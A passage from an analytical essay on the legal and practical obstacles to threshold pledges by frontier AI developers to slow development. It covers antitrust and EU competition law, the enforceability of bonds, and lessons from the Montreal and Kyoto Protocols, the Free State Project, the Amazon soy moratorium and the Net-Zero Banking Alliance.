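Informal government approval does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had provided. For the same reason, Trump's signature on the White House accord would not protect its other signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slower pace of development. Nothing reported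 about the accord suggests it went through the Defense Production Act procedure.

### Asking for a law

Competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The five developers could jointly ask Congress to make everyone wait 60 days before using a new model in research, as Amodei proposes.

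Developers could not safely agree with one another to wait as a way of pressuring Congress. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had agreed to stop representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The boycott was illegal even though it was aimed at the government.

If the law passed, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, since companies that stop because a statute requires it have not conspired. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

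Congress could also permit a pledge without requiring one. Felstead suggests changing the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent and time-limited process that others can review. Another approach would follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would let developers warn one another that a model had failed a test, but it would not let them agree to stop work in response.

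| Route | Could it cover shared safety tests? | Could it cover an agreement to hold back? | Who could still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes | Only if the department accepts it | States, private plaintiffs and, if its view changes, the department |
| Standards body | Yes | Unlikely | Anyone, usually under the rule of reason |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes | Possibly, if tied to national defence | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence |
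| Joint lobbying | It covers only the request for a law | No | Nobody, if the lobbying is genuine |
| Statutory exemption | Yes | If Congress says so | Anyone, for conduct outside the exemption |
| Law that requires restraint | Yes | No agreement is needed | Anyone, for agreements beyond what the law requires |

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and specifically mentions limits on technical development. It also covers looser forms of coordination called concerted practices. It can apply to American companies that sell in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

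In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the level the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case shows how the Commission might view a joint slowdown by AI developers. They would be holding back capabilities they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that made their products cleaner, but in both cases competitors agree to develop something more slowly than they could.

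Article 101 has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable and leave substantial competition in place. A pledge that every frontier developer signs would have difficulty meeting the last condition. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, so developers could ask for it before they sign.

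### What a court would enforce

An American court will not order anyone to carry out an illegal agreement. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), a union's benefit funds sued a steel company for payments it had promised to make whenever it bought coal from certain suppliers. The Supreme Court let the company argue that the promise was illegal under antitrust law, because ordering payment would have enforced the conduct the law forbids. In the EU, a prohibited agreement is automatically void.

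A developer that broke a pledge could use the same argument against the other signatories. It could also ask a court to return its bond. The court might order repayment or refuse to help either side, and a cautious bank would probably not pay out until the court ruled.

This uncertainty makes the bond a weaker deterrent. In the five-developer example, a bond of 12 was enough when a developer that breached the pledge had a 50 percent chance of losing it. Suppose instead that the other developers have a 50 percent chance of detecting the breach, and that the courts would then let those developers keep the bond only one time in five. The chance of losing the bond falls to 10 percent, so the bond has to be 60.

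The signatories could send disputes to private arbitrators, but they would need a court to enforce the award if the loser refused to comply. EU courts must set aside an arbitration award that conflicts with Article 101, and American judges can refuse to enforce one that violates public policy. Signatories could still rely on reputation and retaliation without going to court, although a joint decision to retaliate could itself be evidence of a conspiracy.

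Developers can protect the lawful parts of a pledge by putting them in separate contracts. An agreement between one company and its evaluators about access, confidentiality and publication doesn't limit anyone's output, so a court could enforce it. If a judge struck down the joint limit on training, each company would still have to give its evaluators access.

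## How threshold pledges have fared outside AI

Governments, companies and private individuals have made threshold pledges for decades, and some have lasted long enough to show who kept them. The best-documented cases include two treaties, an offer by the European Union, a promise by libertarians to move to New Hampshire, and an agreement among grain traders in Brazil. In several of these cases, collecting signatures was easier than getting the signatories to keep their pledges.

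### The Montreal Protocol

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under *Article 16*, the treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries had ratified it, and those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. Neither a group of small countries nor a few large ones could therefore bring it into force alone. Enough countries ratified for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed and 15 and a half months after governments agreed on the text.

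The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had a year to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later rules restricted exports and products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the import ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. In the five-developer example, joining becomes the better choice if a trade ban lowers a lone outsider's payoff by more than 6. The ban does more harm as membership grows, because the outsider loses more of its market.

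Members that fell behind received help before they faced penalties. When Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss a deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals the treaty controls, and donors helped pay to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000. Every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty by 2009, and countries have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

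In the worst known breach, emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 began to rise after 2012. Scientists who sample the air at remote stations reported the rise in 2018, and others traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Detection took about six years, but it didn't depend on the violators' cooperation.

The Montreal Protocol also required unusually little sacrifice. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and American officials estimated in 1988 that the United States would benefit from the cuts even if no other country made them. The United States, the largest consumer, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, so the treaty is weaker evidence of how parties in one would act.

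### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. It also had a double threshold, according to the United Nations treaty record. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

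Iceland became the 55th country to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, so the delay after that came from the second condition, which required ratifying countries to account for 55 percent of the group's emissions. The United States, which President George W. Bush pulled out in 2001, had produced 36 percent, according to the Sun Journal, leaving 64 percent among the other countries. Russia had produced 17 percent, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, and without it the rest could reach only 47 percent.

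The Kyoto Protocol's weighted threshold gave Russia the most bargaining power, although Russia had very little to give up. Its target let it emit as much as in 1990, and its emissions had fallen by about a third since the Soviet collapse, so it would have permits to sell. Russia used its veto to bargain, and in May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. President Putin then said his country would speed up ratification of the protocol.

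The Kyoto Protocol initially set binding targets for 30 industrialised countries, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*. China, India and Brazil were parties without targets. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the treaty had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for breach was easy to avoid. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, so a country 100 million tonnes over its limit would owe 130 million tonnes of extra cuts. But it would owe them only if it was still a member and had a new target. Canada, which was far above its limit, gave a year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the first period ended. A penalty taken from a deposit paid at the start would have been harder to avoid.

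The 36 countries that remained bound by their Kyoto Protocol targets until the end of 2012 all met them, nine of them only by buying permits or credits. This record overstates what the targets achieved, because much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of Eastern European industry and the 2008 financial crisis. World carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries the targets did not cover.

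A second set of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties to take effect. There was no deadline for reaching that threshold, and the targets took effect only on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

### The EU's offer to cut emissions further

In 2007, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed enough. When climate talks stalled, the EU repeated its "conditional offer to do more" if the major emitters improved their own offers, but it never adopted the 30 percent target.

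The wording was one problem, because nobody had fixed a measure of "comparable" and the EU itself would decide whether others had done enough. Australia, Japan and Norway also made conditional offers, each on its own terms. The elimination procedure for separate conditions would have shown whether any set of these offers could be met together, but no neutral party checked, so governments could all wait for one another.

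The offer was also too small to change much, since the extra 10 points came to roughly 1 percent of world emissions. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (Underdal, Hovi and colleagues, 2012) estimated that a cut by any major emitter would lower the cost of cutting for all the others, which would widen the range of possible deals. But the savings seemed too small to make any country change its policy significantly. Domestic politics made such a change harder, because it tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose from tougher policies.

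In 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel and industrial activity, the EU's emissions were more than 30 percent below their 1990 level. The EU had made the larger cut it had offered conditionally, without getting anything in return. The episode shows how hard it is for others to judge how much a party would give up by fulfilling a conditional offer.

*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested offers of this kind in a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. A leader's conditional promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers. Both of these factors had significant effects only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains. The EU's offer did poorly on the difference it would make to followers. Among AI developers, the condition about gains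 may be harder to meet. Rivals who share Karpf's view that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic have less reason to follow.

Conditional offers may do more to improve the maker's reputation than to influence others. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Only unconditional pledges by one country raised public support for ambitious climate policy in others. Conditional pledges were better suited to winning support at home. The experiments measured public opinion, which is weak evidence of what a government would decide and weaker evidence of what a company would. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's unconditional steps in November could influence people outside the company more than its June offer did.

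### The Free State Project

The Free State Project asked people to sign a statement that they would move to one small American state and work for less government there. The move would begin once 20,000 people had signed. Reason's *Free State Project Participants* describes the condition as a way to keep people from moving and finding themselves nearly alone, which is the purpose of an assurance contract.

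The Free State Project began collecting signatures in 2001, and early signatories chose New Hampshire as the destination in 2003. The organisers had hoped to reach the threshold of 20,000 signatures by 2006, but they had only 9,400 by July 2009, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the University at Buffalo. The Free State Project (2016) announced on 3 February 2016 that it had reached the threshold, which gave signatories five years to move. Almost 2,000 had already done so.

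People moved slowly after the pledge was triggered. InsideSources, a news site, still put the number of movers at about 2,000 in September 2017. Eight months after the deadline, Kitch (2021) wrote in *When it began, ‘I had no idea what it would look like’* that nobody had a precise tally but that arrivals had fallen short. He gives a count of 5,223 and dates it to 2016, but this conflicts with the project's own announcement that year, so the figure probably comes from a later count. If it dates from around the deadline, about 26 percent of the 20,000 had moved by then.

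In March 2026, the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 people had moved in 25 years. Some of them must have signed after 2016, but even if all of them had been among the first 20,000 signatories, only 30 to 50 percent of that group would have kept their pledge.

The weak follow-through is not surprising given the terms. In an essay for hesitant recruits, the project's founder, Jason Sorens, wrote that the statement "isn't a promise" and advised people to sign if they thought they were more likely than not to move. If signatories' chances of moving had been spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, and they had judged those chances correctly, about 15,000 would have moved. Fewer did, because they were too optimistic or their lives changed while they waited. One participant signed in 2006, as number 6,659, and waited ten years for the trigger.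 He planned to move, but in the Free State Project's *Pledging Our Sacred Honor* he told others that they had a right to walk away as long as they notified the project.

Complying also required a large personal sacrifice. The project's director told Laird (2026), in *Free State Project Looks to Connect with People in Nearby States*, that potential movers worry about the winters and about leaving their families. Signatories could keep their familiar lives at home with a clear conscience, because the statement was never a contract.

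Sorens allowed for this. He thought 5,000 activists would be enough to change a state's politics, so the threshold was four times that number. By that standard, the project has done rather well, and one of its supporters is now the majority leader in New Hampshire's House of Representatives.

The proposed walkout by AI researchers could use the same margin by recruiting more signatories than it needs. If only 26 percent followed through, getting 100 people to stop work at each company would take about 385 signatures there. A walkout that started within weeks of signing would probably lose fewer people than one that took 14 years to trigger. But a pledge that needs four of only five companies to hold back can't include such a margin, because the same follow-through rate would require 16 signatories.

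### The Amazon soy moratorium

The Amazon soy moratorium is closer to a pledge among AI developers, because the parties were competing companies. In 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign threatened their reputations, the main grain traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. The cutoff date for clearing later became July 2008. The agreement had no formal activation threshold, but the traders that joined bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy. They renewed it for short periods until 2016, when all parties agreed to continue it indefinitely.

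*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes high compliance with the pact. Before it, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest directly. Afterwards, such clearing fell to nearly zero, although the soy area more than tripled. In its first ten years, the pact reduced deforestation by 35 percent in areas at risk from soy. Some of the pressure to clear land may have moved to other regions, such as the Cerrado savanna, which the pact did not cover.

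WWF-Switzerland funded the research, and WWF's Brazilian branch joined the court case to defend the pact, so the sponsor is sympathetic to it. But the decline in clearing is large, and earlier studies also found it.

Two features made the pact easier to keep. The traders shared one system that checked individual farms, so a company could not easily buy from a forbidden farm unnoticed. The traders also gave up little, because farmers could expand onto at least 9.7 million hectares cleared before the cutoff. An AI developer that holds back its best model has no comparable room to grow within its pledge.

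Pressure from farmers and state governments broke the pact. Brazilian law lets Amazon landowners clear up to 20 percent of their land, and farmers objected that the traders were punishing them for something legal. Mato Grosso, the largest farming state, passed a law that took tax incentives away from companies in the pact. Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (April 2025) reported that the Supreme Court would let the state apply it. Valor International lists similar laws in Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão.

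These laws had the opposite effect of a bond, because they made a company lose money by keeping its promise. In the five-developer example, if the state charges a signatory 4 for staying in, its gain from leaving rises from 6 to 10, and a bond of 6 is no longer enough to keep it in. If the charge is above 10, the developers are worse off with the pledge than without it, even if all five keep it.

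Competition law also put pressure on the Amazon soy moratorium. Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) reports that the soy farmers' lobby Aprosoja started an antitrust case in December 2024. In August 2025, the competition authority, CADE, ordered the traders to halt the moratorium, according to Just Drinks' *Brazil judge suspends move to halt soy moratorium*. CADE was concerned about companies sharing information, so the shared monitoring that had kept traders to the pact became a legal risk. A judge suspended the order within days, and Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) reported that CADE would let the pact run until the end of the year.

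The traders' association announced on 5 January 2026, before the Supreme Court had ruled, that it was leaving the pact. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) linked the decision to the Mato Grosso law. On 12 August, the Court ruled that the pact was constitutional but upheld the state laws that penalised it. Sa Pessoa's *Contradictions found in Brazil’s goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation* calls this a major blow to the pact's future. CADE then closed its cartel investigation, as MLex's *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports. The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left* reports that every trader had left by then.

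The traders faced both the tax laws and the cartel case in January, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, but the tax laws seem to have mattered more. In August the traders' association welcomed the ruling, which had removed the antitrust threat, but still spoke of the pact in the past tense. Six months after the traders left, Rausch and colleagues reported no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the pact's area, which suggests that the traders had not used the pact to fix prices.

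### The banks that left before any verdict

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance did not last as long. Its members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 member banks, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* reports that large banks began to leave in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits. More left after President Trump took office.

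The alliance responded in April 2025 by giving its remaining members more flexibility in setting climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In October, the members voted to close it. Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) puts the final membership at about 120, which is roughly four-fifths of its peak. That count overstates the alliance's health, because the largest American banks were among the members that had left.

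### How frontier AI developers compare

| Case | Parties | How easily others could see a breach | Penalty | What a party gained by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly every country | Fairly easily, from trade records and air samples | Trade bans on outsiders, loss of treaty rights for members | Little, once substitutes existed |
| Kyoto Protocol | 30 countries with targets at the start | Easily, from national emissions reports | Larger cuts later, avoidable by leaving | Savings on cuts or permits |
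| EU's 30 percent offer | One bloc, waiting for several others | Easily, but nobody had defined "comparable" | None | Avoided a deeper cut |
| Free State Project | 20,000 individuals | With difficulty; nobody had a precise tally | None | Kept home, job and family nearby |
| Soy moratorium | Traders buying about 90 percent of Amazon soy | Easily, from shared checks on each farm | Lost reputation and customers | Little at first, then state tax incentives |
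| Banking alliance | Nearly 150 banks at its peak | Partly, from published targets | None beyond damage to reputation | Lower legal and political risk |
| Frontier AI developers | A handful of companies | Easily for releases, with difficulty for training and internal use | None so far | Extra sales, and possibly a lasting lead |

Like the soy traders, AI developers are few enough to negotiate directly and notice who hasn't joined. A pledge about releases would be about as easy to check as the soy pact. But for training and internal use, no method yet reveals violations the way air samples revealed CFC-11 emissions. A six-year delay in detection would be far too long in an industry where leads last months.

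AI developers stand to gain far more from defecting than most of these parties did. The Montreal Protocol and the soy moratorium worked best while complying cost little. When complying became more expensive, as it did for Canada and for the traders, the parties left openly instead of cheating. AI developers may do the same, so a pledge has to deter open withdrawal as well as secret breach.

Developers also lack the Montreal Protocol's strongest tool, a ban on trade with those who refuse to sign. An agreement among developers to stop dealing with a rival could be an illegal boycott. Governments could do more, because they control exports of advanced chips. But the Montreal Protocol let countries that hadn't signed escape its import ban by keeping to its limits. American chip controls give China no such reason to cooperate, because they apply whether or not its developers show restraint.

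The political setting for AI developers looks more like that of the traders and the banks. The US government has dismissed the developers' calls for pacing, and subscribers have already sued four of them over an alleged agreement. The traders in Brazil had given up their pact seven months before they won the argument that it was lawful.

### The failures that left no record

These cases probably make threshold pledges look more successful than they are. A treaty that takes effect has a secretariat, official records and researchers who study it. A pledge that stops at 300 of the 20,000 signatures it needed usually leaves an abandoned web page, and one that company executives discuss in private and drop may leave no record.

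Suppose organisers launch 100 pledges and 20 reach their thresholds. If researchers find 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures, they will count 18 successes and 8 failures, and put the success rate at 69 percent instead of 20 percent.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is one documented failure. It opened for signature in 1996 and can take effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Thirty years later, several of them, including the United States and China, still have not. Its threshold is the closest analogue to a pledge that names every frontier developer and takes effect only if all of them join. Most of the holdouts have nevertheless refrained from nuclear tests since the 1990s, though the treaty may not be the reason.
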